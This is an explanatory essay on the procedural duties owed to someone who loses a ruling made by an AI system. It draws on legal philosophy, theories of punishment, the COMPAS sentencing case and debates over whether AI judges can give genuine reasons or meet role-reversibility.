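# What a person is owed when an AI system rules against them

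## What is owed to someone who loses, and what is not

An adverse decision, or ruling, takes something from a person or refuses them something they sought. Examples include a criminal sentence, a stopped welfare benefit, a rejected job application and a closed account on an online platform. Judges and philosophers have long held that the person who loses keeps certain claims against whoever made the decision. These claims concern how the decision-maker reached the result and carried it out, and they hold even when the result is correct.

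AI systems now make or shape some of these rulings. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, Sales (2025) said automated decisions were already widespread in the private sector and increasingly common in public administration. One of his examples is an opaque algorithm that the British welfare ministry used to choose which benefit claims to investigate. When an AI system makes the ruling, it is unclear which of the things owed to the loser the system can provide and which must come from the institution that deployed it.

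### Losing and being wronged

In an invented case, a benefits agency uses an AI system to check claims. The system finds that one claimant received £2,600 in wages that she did not declare. It claims back 55% of that sum, which is £1,430, and stops her weekly payment of £95 for eight weeks, which costs her another £760. But £900 of the £2,600 was repaid expenses from her employer, not wages. Her undeclared wages were £1,700, and 55% of that is £935, so the agency has overstated her debt by £495.

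The claimant left wages off her claim, so she would owe money however careful the procedure was, but the £935 debt is the only loss that is fair.

Her claim to win depends on the facts and the agency's rules, and on those she has no case for keeping all the money. But she is owed a fair judgment even if her case is hopeless. If the agency had arrived at £935 without telling her that it was looking into her wages, the sum would be right, but she could still complain that nobody gave her a chance to dispute it. If instead the agency had asked her, listened, and found no trace of the expenses because she and her employer had both lost the paperwork, it might have settled in good faith on £1,430. She would then have good reason to want the figure corrected if the receipts turned up, but no complaint about how the agency had treated her.

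A bad procedure often hides whether the result was right. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, a 2026 comparative study, Conticelli describes a hypothetical that her research group based on a real Dutch experience. A restaurant owner applies for a pandemic bonus on a government platform. On the last page, she reads that she does not qualify, and she can neither amend the application nor resubmit it. When she asks the responsible office, an official tells her that the message was a formal denial. Nobody heard her side before or after the denial, and the page gave no reason for it. As Conticelli points out, nobody will ever know whether she was ineligible or had made a clerical mistake that she could have corrected in a minute.

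A judgment can be fair without a sympathetic decision-maker, a result the loser accepts, or an argument that convinces her. The agency may have done everything it owed her even if she still thinks the ruling was mistaken.

### Four duties and their roots

The agency owes her four things. It must give her a hearing, which is a chance to learn the case against her and answer it before a decision-maker who can still be persuaded. The burden it imposes must be proportionate, meaning no heavier than the wrong done or the aim served warrants. It must give her reasons, which are the considerations it offers her to justify the ruling. And it must treat her with respect, as someone who can understand, answer and be answered.

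The oldest sources for these duties are two maxims, which lawyers call natural justice: no one may be a judge in their own cause, and a judge must hear the other side. English judges also swear to do right to all people according to law, without fear or favour, affection or ill will, and they owe this to the losing party as much as to the winner.

*The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct 2002* (Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity, 2002) is the nearest thing to an international code for judges. The group consisted of chief justices and other senior judges. Most came from common-law countries, so they sent their draft to judges from other legal traditions before chief justices settled the text at The Hague in November 2002. In *Strengthening Basic Principles of Judicial Conduct* (2006), the United Nations Economic and Social Council invited states to encourage their judges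 to take the Principles into account. Some states have since adopted the Principles and others have modelled their own codes on them, according to the Judicial Integrity Group's web page, *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct*.

The Principles require a judge to withdraw from a case in which the judge or a family member has an economic interest, unless no other tribunal could hear it. The process must be impartial as well as the decision, and justice must be seen to be done. A judge must also be "patient, dignified and courteous" to litigants, witnesses and lawyers. The preamble refers to the right to a fair and public hearing. But the Principles contain no express duty to give reasons or to keep sanctions proportionate.

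Those two duties, to give reasons and to act proportionately, come from other sources. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues that theorists of the rule of law have concentrated on the form of legal rules, such as whether they are general, public and clear, and neglected the procedures by which officials apply them. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, he lists ten requirements that government must meet before it imposes any "penalty, stigma, or serious loss". They include an impartial tribunal that acts on evidence and argument, legal representation, time to prepare, the right to confront witnesses, and an appeal. The ninth is reasons that respond to the evidence and arguments the parties put forward, which a standard letter would not supply. The duty of proportionality comes from the courts that supervise officials. Sales includes it among the grounds on which an English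 court may review a decision, though only in some cases.

Some of the four duties are more widely recognized than others. Nearly every tradition of judging requires some form of hearing, but the duties to give reasons and to act in proportion vary with the country and the kind of decision.

### Kant's convict

In a footnote to *Groundwork*, his 1785 book on the foundation of morality, Immanuel Kant rejected the familiar rule that one should not do to others what one would not want done to oneself, which might seem a simpler basis for all this. He had just set out his own principle, that one must treat humanity in any person always as an end and never merely as a means, and he didn't want readers to confuse the two. He argued that the familiar rule is at most a limited consequence of his principle. It gives no account of duties to oneself. It also doesn't support a duty to help others, since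 many people would happily go without help if that excused them from giving any. And it supplies no ground for just punishment, because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who sentences him.

The convict tells the judge that, since the judge would not want to go to prison, his own rule forbids him to send the convict there. Almost no judge would want to go to prison, so the argument works against every sentence, deserved or not. The benefits case has the same problem. An official who imagined herself in the claimant's place would not want to repay £1,430, but she would not want to repay £935 either, so asking what she would want does not distinguish the fair loss from the unfair one.

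A defender of the rule can reply that the judge should imagine herself in everyone's place, including that of victims and taxpayers, and ask what she would accept from all those positions. That is a better test, but it is no longer a test of wishes, since the judge is now looking for rules she could accept whoever she turned out to be. Kant's own view is close to this. He held that a person is subject to the moral law only in such a way that he can regard himself as its author.

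Kant's footnote does not say where the judge's duties do come from, but a natural answer is her role. She applies a law that binds her as well as the convict, and she holds an office that comes with tasks. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, mention one duty that is hard to explain in any other way. A judge must give judgment even where the law has a gap, and may not simply declare the matter unclear, whereas a neighbour whom two friends ask to settle a quarrel may decline. The ban on judging one's own case also looks like a duty of office, because people constantly judge their own quarrels in private life and nobody thinks it outrageous.

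If the duties belong to the role, the loser can insist on them without claiming that she should have won. (Retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment, go further and argue that a just sentence itself respects the person who receives it.) Tying the duties to the role also raises the question of whether anything that fills the role, including a machine, takes them on.

### Two accounts of why procedure matters

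On the instrumental account, fair procedure matters because it makes rulings more accurate. The claimant knows what the £900 was for and the agency does not, so asking her is probably the cheapest way to find out. In a review of *Due Process in the Administrative State*, by the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, Cass (1986) describes how the United States Supreme Court adopted a version of this view in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits. Mashaw calls it the model of competence. Under this model, the best procedure is the one that keeps down the cost of errors, which depends on how many there are and how much each one costs.

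If one in ten of the agency's findings contained a £495 error like the claimant's, and a hearing would catch every one, hearings would prevent about £50 of error per case. If each hearing cost the agency £80, hearings would not be worth holding on this account. The harm could be given a higher figure, since £495 means more to a person on benefits than to an agency, but the case for hearings would still depend on whether they prevented more harm than they cost. On the same reasoning, an AI system that made almost no errors without hearing anybody would owe almost nobody a hearing.

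Mashaw had two complaints about this model. Courts would need a vast amount of information about what each procedure achieves and how much people value the interests at stake to apply it honestly. And since legislatures can often get that information more easily, judges who take the model seriously tend to defer to whatever procedure the legislature chose. He concluded that accuracy matters, but as a stand-in for some deeper concern.

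On the dignitary account, a fair procedure treats the person as someone to be reasoned with, and skipping it is an insult whether or not the result changes. For Mashaw, due process protects the arrangements that people need in order to act as moral agents and keep their self-respect. He therefore argues that decisions should be transparent, rational and consistent, and that people should have some part in making them. Waldron finds a similar thought in the American legal theorist Lon Fuller, who wrote that judging people by secret or retrospective laws shows indifference to their "powers of self-determination". Waldron also challenges H. L. A. Hart, who described courts as producing authoritative findings on whether someone has broken a rule. A tribunal that condemned people in their absence, without a hearing, would fit Hart's description, but Waldron thinks it would lack an essential feature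 of a court.

Mashaw admitted that the dignitary account also has a problem, because claims to respect compete with one another and with other public needs, and nobody has a way to weigh them. A hearing may not even show more respect than a rule that a majority of equal citizens voted for. Cass thought the least successful part of Mashaw's book was its attempt to build a general theory out of dignity.

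The choice between the accounts usually makes little difference, because people who get to answer also correct mistakes. Mashaw thought dignity could also explain the value of accuracy, since nobody can plan a life under officials who ignore the facts. The accounts differ when a claimant owes exactly what the system found and would have had nothing to add. On the instrumental account, hearing her wastes money, while on the dignitary account the agency still owes her a hearing. The dignitary account seems to better describe how people understand their own treatment, since few defendants would agree that the guilty need no trial. But dignity alone gives little guidance on how much of a hearing a small debt deserves.

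### When an AI system is the judge

An AI adjudicator is an AI system whose output settles the matter unless a human steps in. A system that only informs a human's decision is a tool. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if no official acts. In the benefits case, the debt stands and the payments stop, so the agency's system is an adjudicator.

Conticelli pairs her restaurant owner with an applicant for a licence to run a newspaper kiosk. The local authority asks an AI programme for an opinion, then makes the decision itself. The applicant has neither a licence nor a refusal until an official decides, so the programme is a tool. Conticelli adds that the opinion may end up determining the decision, and an official who signs whatever the programme recommends has in effect let it decide.

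Not every automated ruling involves AI. Sales uses "automated decision-making" broadly, to include even a simple computerised decision tree, and reserves "AI" for self-directed and adaptive systems whose results even their programmers may not foresee. The restaurant owner's platform seems to have applied fixed rules, so it would not count as AI in this sense. She still had the same complaint, that she was given no hearing and no reasons. The difference between the two kinds of system matters more when someone has to explain the result.

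The duties grow with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. A person facing prison can expect everything on Waldron's list. A shop that refuses to refund a £20 kettle owes the customer very little, perhaps a polite reply that names the rule and a way to point out that the shop misread the receipt. The shop also judges its own case, and people accept that. Waldron's list does not apply to the shop anyway, because it covers losses that government imposes. Fuller warned that lawyers tend to "judicialize" every function of government, including tasks poorly suited to a courtroom, such as allocating economic resources.

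English law varies the duties in a similar way. As Sales explains, public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. Statute may create one, judges usually infer one where a decision resembles a court's, and fairness may require one in the circumstances. In *Doody*, for example, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to give reasons when fixing a term of imprisonment.

The benefits claimant's case falls between the prisoner's and the customer's, but it is closer to the prisoner's than you would expect from the money alone. Eight weeks without £95 is a serious loss to someone who depends on it. The finding also stigmatises her as someone who hid income from the state, and stopping her payments looks like a penalty. Any one of these would be enough to meet Waldron's threshold.

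### Two kinds of duty

A further distinction helps to sort what a machine could do for her, though it is this reference's own and not established in law or philosophy. A duty of conduct is met by doing the required thing, whoever or whatever does it. If the agency must tell the claimant which payments it counted as wages, a letter listing them meets the duty whether a clerk or a program wrote it. Other duties are met only if the one who acts has a certain standing, understanding or attitude. The Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity asks for both kinds. It asks judges to stand down from cases in which they have money at stake, which is a duty of conduct, and to decide "in accordance with a conscientious understanding of the law", which appears to require somebody who understands and has a conscience.

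Several duties, including courtesy, are hard to classify as owed or not owed. A program can write courteous sentences, which is enough if courtesy is only a matter of wording. But if courtesy is supposed to express regard for the person, the program's sentences may not do that.

How a duty is classified depends partly on why procedure matters. Someone who cares only about accuracy will treat nearly all the duties as duties of conduct, because a procedure that catches the £900 has served its purpose no matter what carried it out. The dignitary account leaves the matter open. Suppose the claimant uploads proof of her expenses and the system lowers the debt to £935. Her answer has changed the ruling, but it is much harder to say whether anyone has reasoned with her.

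## Why a fair ruling can respect the person it goes against

Philosophers of punishment have studied how a court could reason with the person its ruling harms. Retributivists answer that when a court blames a convict for something he chose to do, it acknowledges that he is able to choose. If they are right, some of the respect owed to the person who loses is shown in the ruling itself, not only in the hearing before it.

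### Hegel's thief

The best-known version of this argument is in section 100 of *Philosophy of Right* (1821), by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Hegel starts from what makes an act a crime. A thief who knowingly takes someone's bicycle denies that she can own things, while someone who mistakes it for his own is only wrong about who owns it. Du Bois-Pedain explains in *Hegel and the justification of real-world penal sanctions* that, on Hegel's view, the thief treats the owner as an animal or an object.

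Hegel thinks that a rational being who acts also lays down a rule, and the thief is a rational being. His rule is roughly that one person may override another's will. He recognised that rule by acting on it, so when a court overrides his will, it judges him under his own law. Hegel concludes that the punishment is both just and the thief's right, and that through it "the criminal is honoured as a rational being". The state denies him that honour if it bases the punishment on anything except his own act, or if it merely tries to make him harmless, as it would a dangerous animal.

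When Kant's convict tells the judge that she would not want to go to prison either, she can therefore reply that she is holding him to a rule he has already acted on, whatever either of them wants.

But hardly any real thieves want to go to prison. Du Bois-Pedain discusses Alice Ristroph, a critic who thinks Hegel gives real criminals no reason to see their punishment as something they willed. A defender can reply that Hegel is talking about what the theft commits the thief to, not what he wants. That would explain why the thief can't consistently complain about being punished, just as a queue-jumper can't complain when someone pushes in ahead of him, but it doesn't explain why punishing him would honour him.

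Du Bois-Pedain thinks the best defence of the claim appeals to censure, the blame that a conviction or punishment expresses towards the person judged. To censure someone is to recognise him as a moral person, since we don't blame objects. She admits that this makes the suffering harder to justify, because hurting someone may be incompatible with recognising him as a person.

### Morris and the right to punishment

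The American philosopher Herbert Morris reached a similar conclusion in *Persons and Punishment* (1968) without any theory of what a criminal wills. He compared two ways a society might deal with people who harm others. In a punishment system, officials penalise people who choose to break the rules, while in a therapy system they treat the harmful behaviour as a symptom and try to cure its cause.

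Michael Green's 2007 class notes for Pomona College, *The Right to Punishment*, set out Morris's argument for a right to be punished. Everyone benefits from living among people who restrain themselves, and everyone bears the burden of restraint. Someone who breaks the law takes more freedom than others have, and punishment restores the balance. This can't be the whole argument, because a therapy system might keep the balance better by stopping people before they upset it.

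Morris therefore adds that everyone has a right to be treated as a person, which includes having their choices respected. He also assumes that any society needs some system for regulating behaviour. Of the two systems he compares, only the punishment system makes what happens to someone depend on what they chose. So if a society owes its members respect for their choices, it owes them the punishment system, and in that sense each of them has a right to punishment. Another set of notes, Pomona College's *The right to punishment*, records Morris's further claims that the right to be treated as a person is absolute, that nobody can give it up, and that anyone who denies it denies all other rights too.

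The two systems differ most clearly in what officials can do before a person has committed a crime. In the extreme version of the therapy system that the Pomona College notes describe, officials could treat anyone who has the underlying condition. Under the punishment system, officials have to wait until the person chooses to commit a crime.

A right to punishment is odd because hardly anyone would claim it. Green points out that he can waive or trade his right to his watch, but a criminal can't waive his punishment. Green prefers to say that a criminal's choice gives society a new liberty to punish. That would explain why the prosecution can trade away part of a punishment in a plea bargain. Morris could answer that the right is to live under a system of punishment, and doesn't give anyone control over a particular sentence. This seems the better reading. A convict offered six months of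 treatment instead of three years in prison would probably take the treatment, but he might still not want to live in a country where officials could treat anybody for as long as they saw fit.

Green objects, more seriously, that Morris ties being a person to making choices. Babies and people in comas do not make choices of the relevant kind, yet many people would call them persons. If a person is a living human being with needs and weaknesses, then caring for an offender could respect him as much as punishing him would. Morris's comparison may show only that therapy is disrespectful when officials use it to bypass someone's judgment.

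### Calling a person to answer

Antony Duff, in *Penal Coercion and the Apology Ritual*, starts with a political community whose members owe one another equal concern and respect, rather than with the thief's own law or a balance of benefits and burdens. Some wrongs violate the values that hold the community together, and a community that ignored those wrongs would betray the victims and, he thinks, the wrongdoers too. It should respond with a trial, which summons the accused to answer to a charge, even if his first answer is only "not guilty". If the prosecution proves the charge, he must answer for what he did by offering a justification or excuse, or by accepting the conviction.

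On Duff's account, a court that convicts someone both finds that he committed the crime and censures him for it, hoping that he will come to share its judgment. Duff distinguishes communicating blame from merely expressing it. A crowd that jeers at a prisoner expresses blame and needs no response from him. When a court communicates blame, it appeals to the offender's understanding and seeks a response, ideally remorse and some attempt to make amends, though he remains free not to give one.

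Andrew von Hirsch, who also sees punishment as censure, argues that a sanction without blame, even if it prevented just as much crime, would give the offender no moral judgment to respond to. A person who has been blamed can admit the wrong and try to do better, or argue that what he did was not wrong. A sanction without blame would treat him more like a circus animal, which needs only conditioning or restraint.

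### Objections to the respect argument

A court could presumably blame someone without making him suffer. Brady discusses this objection in *Suffering and Punishment* and credits it to Matt Matravers. Duff answers that words alone are too weak for serious wrongs, and that hardship keeps an offender thinking about what he did when he would rather apologize and forget it. Brady adds that censure has to express fitting emotions, and that hard treatment is one way to do so.

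One of Brady's own examples makes it hard to simply agree with these replies. When Lady Rae sentenced the killer of Assad Shah in Glasgow, she called the murder "barbaric, premeditated and wholly unjustified". Before he had served a day of the sentence, she had condemned him about as strongly as anyone could. The hardship of prison may have made the message more forceful, but it is hard to see why he would have been shown less respect without it. Duff concedes that there are other ways to express blame, and that a court cannot make a man apologise by locking him up. If the argument works, it shows that censure can be respectful, but prison needs some further justification.

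In *Marxism and Retribution* (1973), the American philosopher Jeffrie Murphy accepted the retributive theory in principle but denied that existing societies were entitled to act on it. The theory assumes that a criminal has shared in the benefits of the law and owes something in return. Many of the people courts punish are poor and have had few of those benefits, so it is unclear what they owe. Murphy's argument is most damaging to Morris, who relied on this balance between benefits and obligations. Duff does not treat punishment as repayment, but his account has a related problem, because a community needs some standing to blame. In *Justice by Algorithm* (2023), Taylor cites Tommie Shelby's view that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may have lost that standing. Shelby suggests that such a state should use punishment only to contain violent crime, without claiming the moral high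 ground.

These objections are to particular states, and they leave open whether blame from a state with proper standing could be respectful. They also apply outside prisons. If a benefits agency's forms were so confusing that most claimants filled them in wrongly, the agency might be entitled to recover overpayments, but it would have little standing to call anyone dishonest.

Sofia Jeppsson, a philosopher at Umeå University, challenges the idea that blame shows respect. She targets an argument by P. F. Strawson, who distinguished two attitudes that people can take towards one another. Someone who takes the participant attitude sees the other as a fellow member of the moral community, cares what he thinks, and resents it when he behaves badly. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees him as a thing to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson said you can talk and even negotiate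 with someone you see this way, but you can only pretend to reason with him. His followers conclude that retributive punishment belongs with the participant attitude because it holds people responsible.

Jeppsson answers with the example of an old method of training dogs. The trainer first teaches a command and then, once she thinks the dog is capable of obeying it, punishes him when he doesn't. She makes demands of the dog, thinks well of his abilities and may even take his disobedience personally. But if he snarls when she twists his ear, it never occurs to her that he might have a legitimate complaint. So it is possible to make demands of others and punish them without respect of the relevant kind, which requires that they can answer back.

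Jeppsson thinks that even an ideal criminal court is too one-sided to be fully respectful. The defendant can't hold the court responsible in turn, walk away as he could from a quarrel with a friend, or win by persuading the judge that the law is wrong. An animal rights activist who took a farmer's pigs and rehomed them as pets may believe he rescued them, but the court has to call it theft. A defender of such courts can reply that judge and defendant are equal before the law, since a judge who stole pigs would face the same kind of trial. Jeppsson accepts that this is a kind of equality but points out that opponents of retributivism believe in it too.

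Her evidence about actual prisons is weaker. She reports that American former prisoners who commented on online clips of rehabilitation-focused prisons in Norway agreed that the guards seemed to treat prisoners as human beings. None complained that rehabilitation was manipulative. People who comment on videos are not a representative sample, but their remarks count against the assumption that offenders find harsh punishment more respectful.

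Jeppsson allows that a court can take a mixed attitude, in which officials talk to the accused as a rational person and give him reasons. This suggests that any respect a ruling shows the person it goes against depends on his chance to answer, and that blame alone is not enough to show it.

### Rulings that blame nobody

Most adverse decisions don't censure anyone. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, on whom Taylor draws, distinguished punishments from penalties such as parking fines, which cost money but don't carry the stigma of prison. A refused loan is even less like a punishment. The bank doesn't think the applicant has done wrong, so it would be absurd to say that she has a right to the refusal or that it honours her.

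In the invented benefits case, the agency could recover the overpayment without blaming the claimant, just as a shop can ask for money back after giving someone too much change. But stopping her payments for eight weeks looks like a penalty.

Hegel, Morris and von Hirsch all rejected the alternative in which officials only try to control what a person might do next. That alternative also matters for the blameless rulings, because an agency can control people without accusing them. Suppose the benefits system ignored the claimant's wages and instead scored every claimant on age, postcode and how often they change jobs. It stops payments to anyone above a certain score because claimants with high scores often conceal income. Her payslips would make no difference, since the score doesn't depend on whether she concealed anything. The system in the original example miscounted her wages, but its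 ruling rested on a claim about what she had done, which a receipt could prove wrong.

Judges in several American jurisdictions already use scores of this kind from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates a defendant's likelihood of reoffending on a ten-point scale. The score is based on answers to 137 questions. The defendant answers some of them, and the other answers come from his criminal record. As Taylor explains, a higher score is supposed to indicate a longer sentence, other things being equal.

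The New York Review of Books describes the leading case, *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he consistently denied. In a plea bargain, he admitted two lesser charges, driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and trying to flee a traffic officer. The sentencing judge then received a report in which the COMPAS program rated him a high risk for future violent crime. Loomis could dispute an account of what he had done in the car, but it is harder to see how he could dispute a prediction that he was likely to commit violent crimes.

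It is sometimes acceptable to base a ruling on a prediction. Parole boards made predictions long before they had software, and a lender has to ask whether an applicant will repay. But a person can defensibly demand that what she has done and said should count, so that she isn't merely managed as a risk. An applicant who has paid her rent on time for ten years can ask the bank to consider that record, but nothing she has done will count if the bank decides by her postcode.

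A prediction also matters less when it only tells officials where to look, as the British welfare ministry's algorithm did. A claimant selected for investigation has some cause for complaint if the selection is biased, but she can still expect the investigators to judge her on what she did. On the dignitary account, this differs in principle from ruling on the prediction itself, because a person has no part in a ruling that she cannot affect by anything she does or says. Someone who cares only about accuracy will see no such difference and will prefer whichever method makes fewer mistakes.

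### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

A machine could rule accurately on conduct rather than risk. Taylor asks whether anything would still be missing. He imagines two judges who pass equally good sentences. Judge Judy considers the relevant factors and decides for herself. Judge Joe always follows the recommendation of a program called ProTRACTOR, which chooses sentences as well as Judy does.

Taylor thinks that Joe's sentences don't condemn anyone. When Judy gives one burglar a longer sentence than another, she conveys that the first burglary was worse. Joe doesn't convey this, because he hasn't considered which was worse. Taylor distinguishes whether Joe could be blamed for an unjust sentence, which he leaves open, from whether the sentence is Joe's own. He claims it isn't, in the sense that it doesn't reflect Joe's reasoning or values. If ProTRACTOR had a hidden racial bias, for example, we couldn't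 infer from its biased sentences what Joe thinks of anyone's race. It would be fair to ask Joe why he relies on the program, but not why this burglar got four years.

Taylor thinks courts might still be able to use such programs. One remedy is to require judges to understand the recommendation and then decide for themselves. He doubts that this would work reliably, because the programs may be too complex, companies keep some of them secret, and people tend to trust a computer's answer too much. He therefore allows the condemning to happen earlier, when the program is designed. If members of a public agency design a program to give harsh sentences for certain crimes, they condemn those crimes through it. But they must be acting for the political community, because part of the point of condemnation is to show victims that the community takes their rights seriously. A private company can't do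 that on its own authority. Taylor calls this requirement "meaningful public control" and says it is hard to meet with machine learning, where no programmer writes the rules that produce the sentence.

Jesper Ryberg, a philosopher at Roskilde University, replied to Taylor in 2024. He notes that Malaysia has already introduced systems designed to determine sentences in cases that include rape and drug possession. He first questions whether sentencing needs to condemn anyone. If condemnation matters because it does good, for instance by supporting victims' self-respect, Taylor should show that it has this effect and that nothing else in the process already achieves it. The conviction may already have condemned the offender, and the punishment may condemn him afterwards. Even a real loss at sentencing might be worth accepting if algorithms made sentences more uniform, faster or cheaper. Ryberg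 argues that retributivists who think offenders deserve condemnation have no more reason to object, because if two years in prison expresses the right amount of blame, the court gives the offender what he deserves by imposing that sentence.

Ryberg then grants that sentencing should condemn the offender and asks why Joe can't do that. Suppose both judges tell an offender, in the same words and in open court, that he did wrong and will spend a year in prison. The two statements are equally public, so Taylor's requirement that condemnation be public doesn't distinguish them. The reasoning inside ProTRACTOR may be hidden, but so is much of Judy's, since judges don't report every consideration and may not know what influenced them.

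Ryberg also doesn't think that condemnation requires the judge to have a negative attitude. Judges who deal with petty thefts all day probably feel very little, and sometimes they pity the person they are sentencing. If that ruled out condemnation, many ordinary sentences would not condemn anyone. Joe may well disapprove of the offender anyway, since he knows from the trial what the man did.

He also doubts that a sentence has to come from the judge's own reasoning and values. Some countries set fixed fines for minor shoplifting, and a judge who imposes one can still tell the shoplifter that he did wrong. American judges who oppose "three strikes" laws, which impose severe sentences on repeat offenders, still seem to condemn the people they sentence under them. And Joe still holds a public office when he takes a program's advice.

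Ryberg ends with an analogy. A president apologises to a minority group for past mistreatment by the state and offers compensation, and officials use an algorithm to work out the amount because the calculation is complicated. Ryberg finds it very hard to believe that this would spoil the apology. He thinks Joe can likewise condemn an offender sincerely when a program has worked out the length of the sentence.

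### When no human judge remains

Ryberg defends algorithms as advisers, so Joe always pronounces the sentence. Some of Ryberg's points would hold without Joe. Human reasoning would be no less opaque, and sentencing by machine might still be quicker and more uniform. A jury's guilty verdict could also condemn the offender even if a machine then set the term.

His other points depend on Joe, because an adjudicator that works alone has no human colleague who learned about the crime at the trial and disapproves of it, and no judge whose public office gives weight to the words. The analogy with the apology also changes if no human is involved. Ryberg's president decides to apologise and leaves only the amount to the algorithm. If the algorithm also decided whether to apologise and sent out the letters, and no official had considered what the state had done, the recipients could reasonably doubt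 that anyone had apologised to them. And if a machine gave the verdict as well as the sentence, there would be no earlier human conviction to express condemnation.

A defender of the machine could say that the institution condemns the offender through it. Fixed fines seem to work like this, since the legislature has already decided how serious the offence is. Taylor's public designers would do the same for a sentencing program. But the designers have only condemned a type of conduct, and they know nothing about the person being sentenced. Duff holds that a community must not only condemn wrongs "in advance and in the abstract" but also respond to the particular wrong once someone has committed it, and call that person to answer.

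Duff's requirement seems right for serious accusations, but it would be excessive for a parking fine, which few drivers take as a judgment of their character. The benefits agency's demand for the £935 is closer to the parking fine, because the agency can recover the money without condemning the claimant. Leaving out a human judge therefore removes no censure from that part of the ruling. The eight-week stop is closer to a serious accusation and is harder to defend. If it is meant to punish her for hiding income, somebody at the agency should have considered whether she hid it or made an honest mistake, and in the example nobody has.

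## Deciding whether a machine may give the ruling

In the benefits case, the agency lets its AI system rule alone. It could instead have the system draft each ruling for an official to sign, or leave the ruling to an official who uses the system only for research. If an official had to sign the demand for £1,430, she might ask what the £900 was for. She might also sign it without reading it, and then no human would have reviewed the claimant's case despite the signature.

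Accuracy is the most familiar reason for preferring a human judge, but it could come to favor machines as they improve. Some writers have therefore looked for a reason people are owed a human judge even when a machine would make fewer mistakes.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines to eventually catch the errors that now justify keeping humans involved. They argue for human judges on democratic grounds instead. In a democracy, they say, people who judge others must be open to judgment themselves, so that the two sides could always swap places. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone of drunk driving must obey the same law and could later be a defendant herself.

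In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, the American legal scholar Pasquale (2021) quotes Brennan-Marquez and Henderson on why role-reversibility matters, meaning that whoever judges could also be judged. The judge can say that citizens have imposed these limits on themselves, and that this time somebody else has to answer to them. The defendant can say that citizens like her run the process, even though somebody else is judging this time. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think that without role-reversibility, people would receive rulings as if from an oracle, and they value it even if it does nothing for accuracy. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, since a machine can't go to prison or lose its benefits.

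Pasquale adds that courts owe people a judge who can feel what is at stake, such as the boredom of prison or the desperate need that follows losing benefits. This requirement is separate from role-reversibility. A judge who has always been rich meets the role-reversibility requirement because she could in theory lose everything and have to claim benefits, but she may have no idea what it is like to lose £95 a week.

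Human judges often fall short of both requirements. The state can't deport a citizen who works as an immigration judge, and a youth court magistrate is too old to be tried there. Few people would call their rulings illegitimate for that reason. A defender of the requirements could say it is enough for citizens in general to live under the laws they apply. But then a machine that applied those laws might be acceptable too, as long as its designers and operators had to live under them.

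Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, gives a more general reply. He accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when humans judge, but thinks it is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends another way. One such end could be to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. A benefits agency might achieve that by running the same system on its own officials' expense claims.

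This reply works only if role-reversibility is valuable solely for what it achieves, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say it also has value in itself. That disagreement is hard to settle in general, though their view is more convincing for some rulings than for others. Having a fellow citizen decide seems to matter when the ruling is about whether someone is a criminal, and much less when it is about how much someone owes.

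### Whether a machine can decide for reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi also opposes AI judges, but on other grounds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi supposes that one of these Martians becomes a judge. It calculates where every particle will go and so predicts, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have written. A second creature, the syntax monster, predicts judgments just as perfectly from statistical patterns in earlier texts.

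Suppose the Martian and the monster each order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only answer that, given how particles were arranged, a court's printer would have printed this order. The monster can only answer that certain characters tend to appear in certain places. Neither answer is even an attempt to show that Tom ought to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably walk away "with a chuckle", as he could if a human judge told him she had ruled against him because she had missed lunch.

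The monster would make a good economist, because economists base their forecasts on causes and correlations. But we expect a judge to decide for reasons that could justify her decision. According to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, AI systems also work from correlations, so their rulings will always lack such reasons, even if nobody can tell the rulings apart from a human's.

The American law professor Eugene Volokh sees little reason to prefer human judges for the great majority of legal questions once AI judges can write persuasive legal arguments. He asks only that the machine give reasons that support its decision, not that it explain how it reached the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that such reasons have no more to do with the basis of the ruling than reasons an onlooker might think up afterwards. He adds that many cases have no single right answer in advance. In those cases, the outcome is right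 partly because a court reached it by a process that people can defend, and he thinks a process that weighs reasons is easier to defend than one that matches patterns.

This argument is weakest where it infers what a machine cannot do from how it works. A human judge's brain also works by physical causes, and a complete description of her neurons would not mention the law, but nobody concludes that she had no reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that his two creatures can only predict. The dispute is over whether real AI systems are like them, and he largely settles it by definition, by treating a machine that decides for reasons as science fiction.

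It might be better to ask whether the ruling changes when the reasons change. Suppose the system lowers the debt of every claimant who proves that some of the money she received was reimbursement for expenses, however she words her letter, and refuses those who merely use the word "expenses". It then at least behaves as if it followed the rule that expenses aren't wages. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that this is still only a very good correlation, but the claimant would have most of what she wanted from a judge who understood her.

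He also applies his objection widely, to loan decisions and to payment orders that judges copy out of software. The objection seems stronger for some parts of a ruling than for others. Multiplying a sum by 55% requires no understanding, because officials or legislators have already chosen the rate for their own reasons. Deciding whether a payment was wages or expenses takes some judgement, and the agency's system got that decision wrong.

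### Against a general right to a human decision

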